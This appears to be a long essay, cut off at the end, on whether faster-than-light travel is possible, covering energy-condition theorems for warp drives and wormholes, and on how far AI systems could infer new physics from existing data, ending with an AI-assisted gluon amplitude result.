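The dominant energy condition implies the weak one, which implies the null one, so matter that violates the null condition violates all three.

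The weak energy condition requires that no observer measure a negative energy density, so finding one group of observers who measure a positive one is not enough. *Generic warp drives violate the null energy condition* (Santiago, Schuster and Visser, 2021) gives an example of matter that, at rest, has a positive energy density ρ and a tension four times as large in every direction. An observer moving through it at speed v (as a fraction of light speed) measures an energy density of ρ(1 − 4v²)/(1 − v²), which is −0.69ρ at 0.6c.

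Ordinary matter and light satisfy all the conditions in the table, but quantum fields can break them. In the Casimir effect, two uncharged metal plates very close together attract each other, and the energy density of the electromagnetic field between them is lower than in empty space. This density is about −0.0004 joules per cubic metre when the plates are a thousandth of a millimetre apart. The 2026 warp bubble would need a density 10⁴¹ times as negative. This comparison leaves out the positive energy of the plates, which far outweighs the negative energy between them.

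### Why faster-than-light designs need negative energy

Olum (1998), in *Superluminal travel requires negative energies*, set out to show that no change to Alcubierre's design would avoid the need for negative energy. He first had to define faster-than-light travel, because a metric can appear to allow it when it doesn't. In his example, light seems to reach any distance in a finite time, but the metric is flat spacetime in misleading coordinates, and the destination is moving towards the traveller.

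Olum's definition counts a path as faster than light if it is quicker than every path right beside it. The comparison uses a small flat patch of space around the starting point and another around the destination. A signal following the path must reach the destination, and no signal from any other point of the first patch can reach any point of the second by then.

He also assumes the generic condition, which holds if the path meets ordinary matter or a sideways tidal force at least once. Under these assumptions, the weak energy condition must fail somewhere on the path.

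The proof follows a bundle of light rays that leave the first patch side by side. Gravity from matter with positive energy can only bend the rays towards one another, which is why galaxies act as lenses. For the middle ray to arrive ahead of the others, the bundle must be spreading at the destination, or at least not converging, and only negative energy could cause that. The argument uses only the null condition, so it shows that this weaker condition fails too.

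*Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023), by Shoshany and Snodgrass, studies how warp drives could lead to time travel. Le reports that the two dispute whether the theorem covers the best-known drives, arguing that the generic condition fails for a wide class that includes Alcubierre's.

Santiago and colleagues take a different approach, which does not depend on that condition. They consider every metric of the form

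ds² = −dt² + (dx − u dt)² + (dy − v dt)² + (dz − w dt)²

where u, v and w can vary from place to place and moment to moment. This is the class Natário described, and it covers the large majority of published warp drives. At each moment space is flat, and freely falling clocks keep the same time as clocks far away. Every drive in the class breaks the strong energy condition, a further assumption, roughly that gravity always attracts, and this holds whatever the metric does at large distances.

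The weak energy condition also fails if the warp field weakens fast enough with distance. The total energy that freely falling observers measure across all of space is then minus a sum of squares. This total is never positive, so positive energy in one region must be balanced by negative energy in another.

The proof that warp bubbles violate the null condition needs further assumptions. The warp field must fade far from the bubble, and the wall must be thick enough for freely falling observers to pass through it without entering the flat region inside. The proof follows one such observer, who starts at rest in front of the bubble, is dragged forward by the wall for a while, and ends at rest behind it. Let K be the rate at which a small cloud of dust around the observer expands, as a fraction of its volume. K is practically zero both before the bubble arrives and after it passes. If the null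 condition held everywhere, K could never increase along this path, so it could not fall and then recover, and would have to stay at zero. But a direct calculation shows that bubbles in which K is always zero, like Natário's, also violate the null condition.

The proof shows that moving bubbles in this class need exotic matter at any speed, even below the speed of light. It does not apply to drives in which space is curved at each moment or clocks inside run at a different rate. Le extends the evidence slightly beyond this class. He calculated bounds on the null condition over the entire wall of each of four drives, including a design by Chris Van Den Broeck in which space is curved, using arithmetic that accounts for rounding errors. The condition failed in all four walls at the sizes and wall thicknesses he tested.

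### Quantum limits on negative energy

The theorems show only that exotic matter is necessary, and the Casimir effect shows that a little of it can exist. Olum points out that a light ray crossing the gap between Casimir plates would arrive slightly ahead of neighbouring rays and so meet his definition of superluminal travel. His calculation ignores the plates' mass, so he leaves open whether a ray that avoided the plates would arrive even sooner.

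Lawrence Ford and Thomas Roman worked out how much negative energy quantum fields permit. For a simple field in flat spacetime, they proved that an observer who averages the energy density over a time of about τ can never get a result below

−3ħ/(32π²c³τ⁴)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Over the time light takes to cross a thousandth of a millimetre, the average can be as low as −0.0003 joules per cubic metre. Over ten times as long, the limit is ten thousand times closer to zero.

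Pfenning and Ford applied this limit, known as a quantum inequality, to Alcubierre's bubble. The negative energy density that a wall needs falls with the square of its thickness, but the density that the inequality allows falls with the fourth power, so only very thin walls satisfy it. At light speed the wall can be at most about 100 Planck lengths thick, or 1.6 × 10⁻³³ metres, which is 10¹⁸ times smaller than a proton. A 100-metre bubble with such a wall needs energy equivalent to about −6 × 10⁶² kilograms, roughly ten billion times the mass of the visible universe. *Warp drive basics* (2021), by Alcubierre and Francisco Lobo, calls this amount "absurdly enormous".

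This estimate is less secure than the theorems. Pfenning and Ford assume that the flat-spacetime limit still holds over times short enough for the curvature not to matter, and their factor of 100 depends on how short they take those times to be. The total energy also depends on the shape of the bubble. Van Den Broeck kept the outside of the bubble microscopically small and expanded the space inside it, so that a ship fits into a pocket behind a tiny neck. *On the (im)possibility of warp bubbles* puts the energy for this design at the scale of a star's mass and finds that it still satisfies the quantum inequality. That is far less energy than Pfenning and Ford's estimate, but nobody knows how to collect even a gram of negative energy.

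Another quantum effect may destroy any bubble that goes faster than light. For the crew, the rear wall acts like the edge of a black hole. Things can leave the bubble through it, but nothing behind it can get in. The front wall acts like the edge of a white hole, a black hole in reverse, so things ahead can get in through it but nothing in the bubble can get out that way. *Semiclassical instability of dynamical warp drives* (Finazzi, Liberati and Barceló, 2009) calculates that radiation from quantum fields accumulates at the front wall, and that its energy grows exponentially until its own gravity disrupts the bubble. The growth time is roughly the time light takes to cross the wall. With walls as thin as the quantum inequality requires, that is under 10⁻⁴⁰ seconds, and the radiation inside would have a temperature of around 10³⁰ degrees. If someone could build a wall a metre thick, the interior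 would stay cold, but the bubble would still last only some nanoseconds.

*On the impossibility of superluminal travel* (2010) treats this as convincing evidence against any stable drive faster than light. However, the basic calculation uses only one dimension of space. *Warp Drive Aerodynamics* (2022) points out that in more dimensions the instability depends on the structure of these horizons, so a bubble with a different shape might behave differently. The calculation also treats gravity classically, as the work on time machines does. A bubble slower than light has no such horizons and avoids the problem.

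### Claims of warp drives with positive energy

Since 2020, several physicists have claimed that warp drives can work without negative energy. Erik Lentz made the most consequential of these claims and restated it in *Hyper-Fast Positive Energy Warp Drives* (2022). He described a faster-than-light drive whose energy density was supposedly never negative for freely falling observers. If so, an ordinary plasma could have supplied the matter.

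Lentz's design belongs to Natário's class, and Santiago and colleagues had proved that designs of its type have exactly zero total energy if the warp field dies away fast enough. Positive energy in one place would then require negative energy in another, so either the theorem did not apply or Lentz had made a mistake. Celmaster and Rubin (2025) repeated his calculation in *Violations of the Weak Energy Condition for Lentz Warp Drives*. Lentz had not given an exact formula for the pattern of diamond shapes that generates his metric, so they reconstructed it from his description and checked it against his plots. They found regions of negative energy. The main function in his construction did not solve his equation, which led to a sign error in the energy density. They then built a corrected version, and another with rectangles in place of diamonds, and both had negative energy.

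In *Introducing Physical Warp Drives*, Bobrick and Martire (2021) limit their claim of positive energy to warp drives that travel slower than light. They describe a warp drive as a shell of material that moves by inertia, so it needs an engine to accelerate, like any other vehicle. Santiago and colleagues object that the paper's specific shell does not move relative to the distant stars. They add that, under the stated assumptions about the shell's pressure, the only solution contains no matter.

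*Constant Velocity Physical Warp Drive Solution* (Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) presents a more detailed shell, which is meant to satisfy all the energy conditions. Its space is not flat, so the theorem about Natário's class doesn't cover it. Barzegar and colleagues question whether the kind of matter Fuchs and colleagues assume is consistent with their metric. That dispute is unsettled, and Le notes that his own tests cannot settle it. Even if the shell works, it would be heavy and travel slower than light, so it would have little bearing on faster-than-light travel.

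The problem of checking only one group of observers also comes up in newer work. Le examined a design by José Rodal whose energy density is mostly positive, and found that freely falling observers would miss about 73% of the places in the sampled wall where some other observer would measure negative energy. Barzegar and colleagues list 37 errors in the warp-drive literature, many of which concern more basic matters than energy conditions, such as how to define a bubble's total mass.

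Huey (2023), in *Membrane Models as a Means of Propulsion in General Relativity*, may have found a gap in the theorems. He joins different spacetimes along infinitely thin membranes and reports a faster-than-light drive that satisfies the weak energy condition everywhere. When a bundle of light rays crosses a membrane, the jump in curvature can spread the rays apart, an effect that Olum's proof attributes only to negative energy. However, the membranes do not close into a finite bubble, and Huey calls the models toys. He does not consider whether they are stable or how quantum fields would affect them. The result means that the theorems cannot exclude every arrangement, but a drive that could be built would need finite membranes, and nobody has shown that the energy condition would still hold with them.

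### Wormholes

A wormhole is a tunnel between two distant regions of space. A traveller who goes through one never overtakes light in the tunnel, but may arrive before light that travelled outside it. In 1988, Michael Morris and Kip Thorne worked out the conditions for a person to pass through safely, which include matter that violates the null energy condition. Light rays converge as they enter the tunnel and spread out again after its narrowest part, the throat. Matter with positive energy would keep them converging, so the matter at the throat has to make them spread out. Lobo's review, *Exotic solutions in General Relativity* (2007), describes the same requirement for warp drives.

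The quantum inequalities limit wormholes in the same way. Pfenning and Ford report that a wormhole that stays open must either be a few Planck lengths across or have its negative energy confined to a band far thinner than the throat is wide.

Physicists have found theoretical wormholes that stay within these limits. In 2018 Juan Maldacena and two colleagues described one held open by the negative energy of quantum fields, much as in the Casimir effect, but the trip through it takes longer than the trip outside. This fits a weaker assumption, the averaged null energy condition, which allows negative energy at some points as long as the total along a complete light ray is not negative. Many physicists trust this condition more than those in the table, and it has been proved for broad classes of quantum fields in flat spacetime. If a suitable version also holds in curved spacetime, wormholes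 may exist without offering a shortcut.

### How sure anyone can be

Travelling through ordinary space faster than light would directly contradict relativity. The evidence for this speed limit is about as strong as evidence in physics gets, since particle accelerators test it daily. General relativity does permit the spacetime geometries of warp drives and wormholes, and the objection to them concerns the matter needed to produce those geometries.

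Assumptions about matter have held up less well than relativity. Physicists once expected pressure never to exceed a third of the energy density, but they now think it does in the cores of neutron stars. Dark energy violates the strong energy condition, and the Casimir effect violates the weak one. A future discovery could weaken the remaining conditions too, but it would have to provide vastly more negative energy than any known source.

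Santiago and colleagues point out that a new theory of gravity would change Einstein's equations but not the geometry of a warp drive. Light rays would still have to spread apart in the wall, and the theory would have to explain why. The other ways out they list are redefining a warp drive, relying on quantum effects at large scales, and accepting time travel or points where spacetime breaks down. They find none of these attractive.

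The philosophy of science offers a broader reason to keep an open mind. We can say that faster-than-light travel is probably impossible if relativity is right about most things and we have no special reason to expect an exception here. To say that the nature of the world rules it out, we would have to know that spacetime really is the smooth four-dimensional thing with light cones that relativity describes. Newton's theory was enormously successful, but its picture of a single universal time turned out to be wrong. This is a reason to doubt scientific realism, the view that successful theories give at least a roughly true picture of the reality behind the measurements. Relativity's picture may not be final either, since it already needs to be supplemented by a theory of quantum gravity.

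Realists can reply that an old theory's picture of the world, like its predictions, usually survives as an approximation. Newton's universal time, for example, still works when everything moves slowly compared with light. If spacetime is an approximation to something else, it probably fails at tiny distances or extreme densities, and a ship crossing the thin gas between the stars would encounter neither. Some physicists suspect that a kind of wormhole connects entangled black holes, but even in that proposal nobody can use the connection to send a message faster than light.

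Faster-than-light travel is therefore not ruled out, but the argument doesn't make it likely. The chance seems very small for anything made of known matter, since the known sources of negative energy fall short by dozens of orders of magnitude and a bubble might not last a microsecond. The chance that undiscovered matter or a failure of relativity would allow it is harder to estimate. Evidence of a preferred frame would raise the chance a good deal, as would a laboratory result that exceeded the limits set by the quantum inequalities by a wide margin. A new warp metric would do so only if someone could make the matter it requires.

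## How much new physics could be inferred from existing data

The remaining hope for faster-than-light travel depends on undiscovered matter or a failure of relativity. An AI system could find either one without new experiments only if existing measurements contain the evidence. Some writers on AI think existing data contain far more information than people have extracted.

### The argument that a little data is enough

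Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in a 2008 short story, *That Alien Message*. It is set in a world where people as gifted as Einstein are a thousand times more common than in ours. One night the stars begin to flicker, once each second for a month and a half. The flickers amount to 4,194,304 bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. Scientists work out that the bits form a grid, which is probably a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second grid arrives. One team uses only the first 32 of its 256 rows to write equations for how the objects move, and predicts the rest well.

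Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall on a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over rival theories. Suppose a theory's starting probability halves with each bit in its shortest description, so that a theory n bits long starts at 2⁻ⁿ. Then n perfectly informative bits could make it the favourite. The equations of general relativity and the Standard Model would fit into some thousands of bits, while one uncompressed webcam picture of 640 by 480 pixels holds more than 7 million.

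Starting probabilities of this kind come from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that tries every theory a computer could run. Nobody can carry it out, because it needs unlimited computing power. But Yudkowsky's argument only requires that a smarter mind could get closer to this ideal than people do, which is hard to dispute.

### What a falling apple leaves open

The argument depends on how many of the bits in a picture bear on gravity, and most do not. A computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the apple example. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them about a nanometre in ten seconds, roughly the width of ten atoms. titotal's figure is ten times smaller because of a division error. A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder than the other apple does. On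 film, the two apples fall side by side and do not visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's idea that masses attract.

The film also fits many other explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, the AI would have to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. Henry Cavendish needed 160-kilogram balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between two objects in 1798. General relativity would be even harder to infer, since it changes the fall of an apple by less than one part in a billion. At the end of his post, titotal reveals that both of his example pictures, an apple and some grass, came from computer graphics software that contained no theory of gravity.

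Some readers replied that the AI might learn more from the light in a real picture than from the fall. Shadows, colours and the bending of light in a water drop could lead it to the laws of electromagnetism, and physicists reached relativity from those laws. This is a better route, though an ordinary camera records few of the details that mattered historically, such as the fine dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight.

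Yudkowsky claimed only that the AI would have general relativity among its hypotheses. That may well be true, but it is much less useful than knowing which hypothesis is correct. The physicists in his story also got new grids every ten years, and they had to make a major change to their theory after the third one.

### Theories that fit the same data

More data of the same kind does not always help either. Consider two theories of gravity. In the first, the force between two masses falls with the square of the distance r, however small r is. In the second, there is an additional attraction that fades out beyond a range λ of a hundredth of a millimetre:

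force = (Gm₁m₂/r²) × [1 + (1 + r/λ)e^(−r/λ)]

The extra term adds 74% to the force at a distance of a hundredth of a millimetre, 0.05% at a tenth of a millimetre, and about 4 parts in 10⁴² at one millimetre. The motions of planets and apples and the best laboratory tests fit both theories, because experimenters have not yet measured gravity well enough at such short distances. Much stronger electrical forces between the test objects interfere with the measurements.

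Bayes' rule gives the odds between two theories after new data:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under theory A) / (probability of the data under theory B)

If both theories give the same probability to everything anyone has observed, the ratio of those probabilities is 1 and the odds between the theories don't change, however intelligent the reasoner is. Philosophers call this underdetermination. A billion videos of falling apples would not help an AI system choose between the theories, but one measurement of gravity at a hundredth of a millimetre would settle the matter.

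Kent (2026) points out in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that nobody has evidence that gravity follows quantum rules. Many physicists believe it must, because they think that combining classical gravity with quantum matter would allow faster-than-light signals. Kent reports that others have refuted the arguments for this, and that many consistent theories combine the two. An experiment could distinguish quantum from classical gravity by placing two tiny masses close together, each in a quantum superposition of two positions. Standard theories of quantum gravity predict that the masses would become entangled through their gravity, while classical theories predict that they would not. The experiment is beyond present technology, and physicists still argue about what it would show.

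Even a perfect experiment could not distinguish between some theories. The physicist David Bohm developed a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. In its usual form, it makes the same predictions for every experiment as the textbook version, although the two describe very different worlds.

Theorists can also adjust a theory when the data go against it. Supersymmetry pairs each known particle with an undiscovered partner. According to *Perspectives and Questions* (2025), theorists had to add one rule to stop protons from decaying too quickly, and need another mechanism to prevent reactions that nobody observes. These additions don't show that supersymmetry is wrong, but they make it hard to refute. An AI system good at inventing theories would make this problem worse. In HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim*, the mathematician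 Jonathan Shock warns that without more data, AI could produce many theories that fit, with no way to choose between them.

The usual way to choose is to prefer the simpler theory. Kent describes a precise version, which picks the theory that needs the fewest bits in total to state the theory and then describe the data with it. The second theory of gravity above has two extra numbers, a strength and a range. If they take ten bits each, the odds against it are about a million to one. But the simpler theory can be wrong. The original Standard Model left out at least seven measured numbers by treating neutrinos as massless, and those numbers turned out to be needed. A theory's length also depends somewhat on the language it is written in.

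This method can still make discoveries in existing data. Kent suggests looking for simple laws of an unfamiliar kind, which would slightly bias the apparently random outcomes of quantum events as a group, making some histories of the universe more likely than others. Nobody has tested most such laws against astronomers' records, and an AI system could test a great many of them.

### Why known theories hide what lies beyond them

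Underdetermination is especially severe in fundamental physics because small-scale details barely affect what happens on larger scales. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) gives the example of Newton, who calculated the orbits of the planets without knowing what was inside them. An effective theory works up to some energy and leaves out whatever happens above it. High energies correspond to short distances, so particle accelerators probe smaller scales by reaching higher energies.

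Particle physicists measure energy in GeV (billions of electronvolts). A proton at rest has an energy of 0.94 GeV. Suppose that an undiscovered particle has a mass equivalent to an energy M, and that two ordinary particles meet at a much lower energy E. They can't produce the new particle, but they can exchange it briefly, which acts as a force between them. The strength of an exchanged photon's effect is proportional to 1/E², and that of the heavy particle to 1/(M² − E²). The ratio of the two is

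E²/(M² − E²) ≈ (E/M)²

Data taken far below the energy of a new particle can be enough to infer that particle, given an effect that stands out and a good theory. The W particle is an example. Its mass is 80 GeV, while a typical radioactive decay releases about 0.001 GeV. The square of the ratio of these energies, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the main reason the weak force is weak. Physicists still noticed its effects in 1896, because it causes a kind of radioactivity that nothing else can. By about 1980 they had used low-energy measurements to predict the W's mass, and CERN found the particle close to that mass in 1983.

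Steven Weinberg, one of the creators of the Standard Model, came to see it as an effective theory. In *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* (2021), he explains that physicists can write down every term that relativity, quantum mechanics and the known symmetries allow, and sort the terms by powers of E/M, where E is the energy of the process being studied and M is the energy scale of the new physics. The Standard Model consists of the terms that do not shrink as M grows. The next ones are smaller by a factor of E/M or (E/M)². He expected M to be between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ GeV.

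For quantum gravity, M is probably the Planck energy, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, at which gravity between two particles would be about as strong as the other forces. CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reaches 1.36 × 10⁴ GeV. The ratio of the LHC's energy to the Planck energy is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵, and its square is about 10⁻³⁰.

No analysis of the LHC's records could find an effect that changes a count of collisions by a fraction of only 10⁻³⁰. If physicists count N collisions, chance alone changes the count by about √N, so an effect that small stands out only when N is greater than 10⁶⁰. The LHC has produced something like 10¹⁷ collisions at most. A collider with magnets like CERN's would need a ring about 2,500 light-years around to reach the Planck energy directly.

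All this assumes that the unknown theory looks like a quantum field theory at low energies. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) questions whether that assumption is justified when spacetime itself might break down. If that objection is right, new effects could appear where an expansion in powers of E/M would not predict them, and physicists would have little idea where to look.

### Effects that escape the suppression

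A very small effect can be detected if nothing else produces the same result. The Standard Model has no ordinary process that makes protons decay, but Weinberg regarded this as an accident of its simplest terms and expected experimenters to see protons decay eventually. A rough estimate of a proton's lifetime is M⁴/(α²m⁵), where m is the proton's mass, α is the strength of the force responsible, about 1/40, and M is the mass of the particle that carries that force. If M is 10¹⁵ GeV, the lifetime is about 5 × 10³¹ years.

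That is far longer than the age of the universe, but a large tank of water contains a great many protons. Physicists in Japan have watched some 10³⁴ of them in the Super-Kamiokande detector for more than two decades without seeing one decay in the expected way. The proton's lifetime must therefore exceed about 2 × 10³⁴ years, so M must be above roughly 5 × 10¹⁵ GeV for forces of this type. Earlier proton-decay experiments ruled out the simplest theory that unified the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces. Physicists can thus use these experiments to test theories at energies hundreds of billions of times higher than the LHC's.

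Neutrino masses may be the first effect of this kind to be observed. They would come from a term proportional to 1/M, which gives an expected mass of about v²/M, where v is 174 GeV, an energy set by the Higgs field. Measurements of neutrinos changing from one type to another require at least one mass of about 0.05 electronvolts or more, which gives an M of about 6 × 10¹⁴ GeV. M could be far lower if neutrinos interact only feebly with whatever exists at that energy. Weinberg admits that this approach did not predict neutrino masses, since Bruno Pontecorvo had already proposed them to explain a shortage of neutrinos from the Sun.

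Distance can also magnify a small effect. Some ideas about quantum gravity imply that light's speed changes slightly with its energy, by a fraction E/M, where E is the photon's energy and M is the energy scale of the effect. In 2009 astronomers recorded a 31 GeV photon from a gamma-ray burst whose light had travelled for about 7 billion years. If M is the Planck energy, the fraction is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸, which would delay the photon by about 1.1 seconds over that journey. The photon arrived within 0.9 seconds of the start of the burst, so an effect of that size looks unlikely. Existing data can therefore test relativity at the Planck energy if the effect depends on the first power of E/M. If it depends on the square, the delay would be about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, too short for any telescope to detect.

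The early universe was hotter than any accelerator, and it left traces that astronomers can still measure. For every billion or so pairs of quarks and antiquarks, there was about one extra quark, and all ordinary matter today comes from those extras. Weinberg notes that many different models explain the excess, so the excess alone is not enough to determine which model is right.

Precise measurements at low energy can sometimes test for particles too heavy for accelerators to produce. In 2023 physicists in Colorado looked for a slight separation of charge in the electron, which the Standard Model predicts is far too small to detect. They found none, and their measurement was precise enough that it can exclude some new particles heavier than any the LHC could produce. Such tests also depend on accurate calculations of what the Standard Model predicts. For about twenty years the magnetism of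 the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, seemed to disagree with the Standard Model. In 2025 theorists adopted a prediction based on newer computer calculations, and the disagreement largely disappeared. An AI system that improved such calculations could confirm or remove other apparent discrepancies without new data.

An AI system could also combine results from more experiments than people can easily handle. *Fundamental Physics in 2025* (2025) recommends translating every measurement into a common set of numbers that describe departures from known theory. At order (E/M)² there are 2,499 such numbers, even without those that would let protons decay. Physicists usually fit a few dozen at a time.

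### Numbers that nobody can derive

Existing data also contain well-known clues that remain unexplained. The clearest example is the Standard Model's nineteen or so parameters, which must be measured because the model doesn't predict them. A theory that derived their values would pass a severe test without any new experiment.

Physicists know the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism, about 1/137.036, to roughly one part in ten billion, or about 33 bits. Arthur Eddington argued on theoretical grounds that its inverse had to be exactly 136, then switched to exactly 137 when measurements came out closer to that. An AI system could make the same mistake much faster. There are nearly nine billion formulas that take 33 bits to write, so a search through all of them would probably find one that fit by luck. To be convincing, a theory has to be much shorter than the digits it explains.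 At present precision, all the numbers in the Standard Model together come to roughly 200 bits, so a short theory that explained them all could be convincing.

Weinberg points to two other puzzles: the density of dark energy and the mass of the Higgs boson should both grow with M, but neither does. If M is the Planck energy, the naive estimate for dark energy is too large by a factor of about 10¹²³. These puzzles are probably the best case for progress by thought alone, and an AI system might find something theorists have missed. Physicists have worked on them for decades without reaching an accepted answer, which could reflect a shortage of either ideas or data.

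### Six open questions

Whether thought alone could settle an open question depends on what is missing.

| Question | Latest state | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What is dark matter? | By the end of 2025, underground detectors had found no particle of it | A new experiment |
| Is dark energy constant? | In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies found hints that it is weakening, short of the usual standard for a discovery | More observations, and better analysis of existing supernova data |
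| How heavy are neutrinos? | The KATRIN experiment showed in 2025 that they weigh less than about a millionth of an electron | A new experiment |
| What is the quantum theory of gravity? | There are several candidates, including the one that Chandrasekaran developed with GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and no measurement favours any of them | A new experiment, and calculations of what each theory predicts |
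| Why do some materials conduct without resistance at unusually high temperatures? | Experimenters found the first of these materials in 1986, and physicists still disagree about the explanation | A calculation, since the equations for the electrons are known |
| Does the theory of gluons on their own have a mass gap, so that its lightest particle has a mass above zero? | Computer simulations give about 1.7 GeV. OpenAI claims a proof that the theory exists, which does not cover the gap | A proof |

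The last two questions are the best suited to a system that can think but not experiment. Answering them is unlikely to change the light-speed limit, because both concern theories that already include it.

### Limits that greater intelligence does not remove

Some questions have no general method of solution, for humans or AI. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually stop. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf extended this to the spectral gap, the energy needed to lift an indefinitely large material out of its lowest-energy state. They showed how to turn any program into rules for the forces between neighbouring atoms on a flat grid, so that whether the material has a gap depends on whether the program stops. A method that could determine whether there is a gap for every set of rules would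 also solve Turing's problem, so no such method exists.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all materials, but physicists can still find the gap in many particular ones. A large enough computer could also calculate the energies of any finite piece. However, the theorem means that a material can behave one way at every size anyone has calculated and differently at a larger size, with no general way to tell in advance. The mass gap is a similar question about gluons, which the theorem doesn't settle because the rules that Cubitt and his colleagues used are highly artificial.

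Other questions take too much computation to answer exactly. A standard simplified model of high-temperature superconductors places electrons on a grid where each site can be empty, hold one electron of either of two kinds, or hold one of each. A grid of 100 sites has 4¹⁰⁰ arrangements, about 10⁶⁰, and an exact description needs a number for each, which is more than any computer could store. Physicists use approximations that need far fewer numbers, and quantum computers may avoid some of the difficulty. A more intelligent system might find better approximations, but it could not do the exact calculation by brute force.

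Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects powerful AI to speed up science enormously. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it partly as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence* summarises five things he thinks would hold such systems back: experiments take time, some problems need data that do not exist yet, some systems are inherently complex, people may resist or have to stay involved, and physical laws set hard limits. His example of missing data is particle physics, where he doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. His examples of hard limits include the speed of light.

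Amodei does not regard all five limits as fixed, because intelligence can, given time, find faster experiments or ways around human obstacles. The data limit therefore depends partly on how quickly anyone can build instruments, and an AI system that designed a cheaper test of gravity at short distances would relax it.

### Whether the laws of everyday life are already known

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that existing data leave no room for new laws in ordinary matter. If there were such room, an AI system might find something useful with existing equipment. Carroll combines the Standard Model with general relativity for weak gravity, which Frank Wilczek named the Core Theory.

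Unlike Newton's theory, an effective theory indicates where it will fail, because its errors grow with E/M. Accelerators have tested the Core Theory in collisions of individual particles up to about 100 GeV. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and even nuclear reactions stay below 1 GeV. If quantum mechanics, relativity and the independence of distant events hold, the theory should be accurate throughout this range, even in situations nobody has tested.

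An unknown particle could still matter if it interacted with ordinary matter, but existing data limit how strongly it could do so. In quantum field theory, any particle that can bounce off an electron can also be produced in a collision between an electron and its antiparticle. Physicists at CERN made such collisions and measured how quickly the Z particle decays, which depends on how many kinds of light particle it can decay into. They found 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino, close to the known three. So no unknown particle lighter than about 45 GeV interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do, and neutrinos interact so weakly that only about one of those passing through a person in a lifetime interacts with their body. A new force could act between larger objects, but it must be weaker than gravity if its range is more than a tenth of a millimetre.

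Carroll adds that no particle discovered since the pion in 1947 has been used in technology. New particles either require enormous accelerators to produce and decay almost at once, or barely interact with anything. This gives reason to doubt that an AI system could quickly turn new physics into a machine. It does not rule out a warp drive, which would operate at energy densities far outside the range that Carroll covers.

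*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a blog post, objects that leading thinkers in many periods, including the ancient Greeks and the physicists who followed Newton, would have made the same claim. Carroll's point about effective theories partly answers this, because earlier theories did not come with an estimate of the range over which they hold. But his answer depends on the assumptions behind that estimate, and he lists ways they could fail. For example, a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles would not.

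*Reductionism, emergence, and Sean Carroll* (2010), by a physicist who studies materials, accepts Carroll's claim but objects to its emphasis. In some thin layers of semiconductor, electrons collectively behave like particles with a fraction of an electron's charge, which was not obvious from the basic equations. Carroll replied that he had never claimed the rest of physics was unimportant. An AI system could make such discoveries for a long time without changing any fundamental law, and they would be more likely than a new particle to lead to useful technology.

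The objection most relevant to faster-than-light travel comes from Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*. Page points out that almost nobody has tested the Core Theory inside a living brain. If conscious experience depends on many atoms at once, and whatever produces it also acts back on those atoms, signals might cross the region involved faster than light. They would arrive between 10 attoseconds (10⁻¹⁷ seconds) and 300 picoseconds (3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds) earlier than light would, depending on the size of the region. Page thinks the effect probably does not exist and doubts that anyone could detect it in his lifetime. Testing for it would require timing signals, perhaps X-rays, across the brain of a conscious person. Existing data cannot replace that test, because nobody has made the measurement.

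## What AI systems have contributed to theoretical physics

Some questions in physics need a calculation or a proof rather than a new measurement, and AI systems have begun to produce both. How much a result shows about AI depends on who chose the problem, and on who checked the answer and how.

### A formula for gluons

The formula that Andrew Strominger and his colleagues published with OpenAI in February 2026 is for an amplitude that theorists had often taken to be zero. Gluons, like photons, spin in one of two directions about their line of travel, which physicists label plus and minus. The amplitude involves one minus gluon and three or more plus gluons, and it includes only diagrams without closed loops, which give the leading approximation.

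The usual argument that it is zero relies on counting. Each gluon has a polarization vector, an arrow that describes how its field oscillates. To produce a number, the calculation has to multiply each arrow by either another arrow or a momentum. Theorists have some freedom in how they describe the arrows, and one choice makes every product of two arrows zero. A nonzero term would then need n momenta, one for each of the n gluons, but the diagrams supply at most n − 2.

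Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, describe a gap in this argument. Two numbers, ⟨ij⟩ and [ij], describe the angle between gluons i and j. The convenient choice of arrows requires dividing by ⟨ij⟩ for each pair that includes the minus gluon, so it fails if ⟨ij⟩ is zero. In ordinary spacetime the two numbers are zero together, when the gluons travel in exactly the same direction. But in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space, ⟨ij⟩ can be zero while [ij] is not, and there the amplitude need not be zero. The formula therefore does not describe a collision that an accelerator could produce, and the physicists say its role in the full theory of gluons is not yet understood.

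They give the amplitude for up to six gluons, by which point it has 32 terms. When one gluon comes in and all the others go out, the expressions become much shorter, and GPT-5.2 Pro guessed the pattern for any number of gluons n:

A = ½(s₂ + t₂) × ½(s₃ + t₃) × … × ½(sₙ₋₁ + tₙ₋₁)

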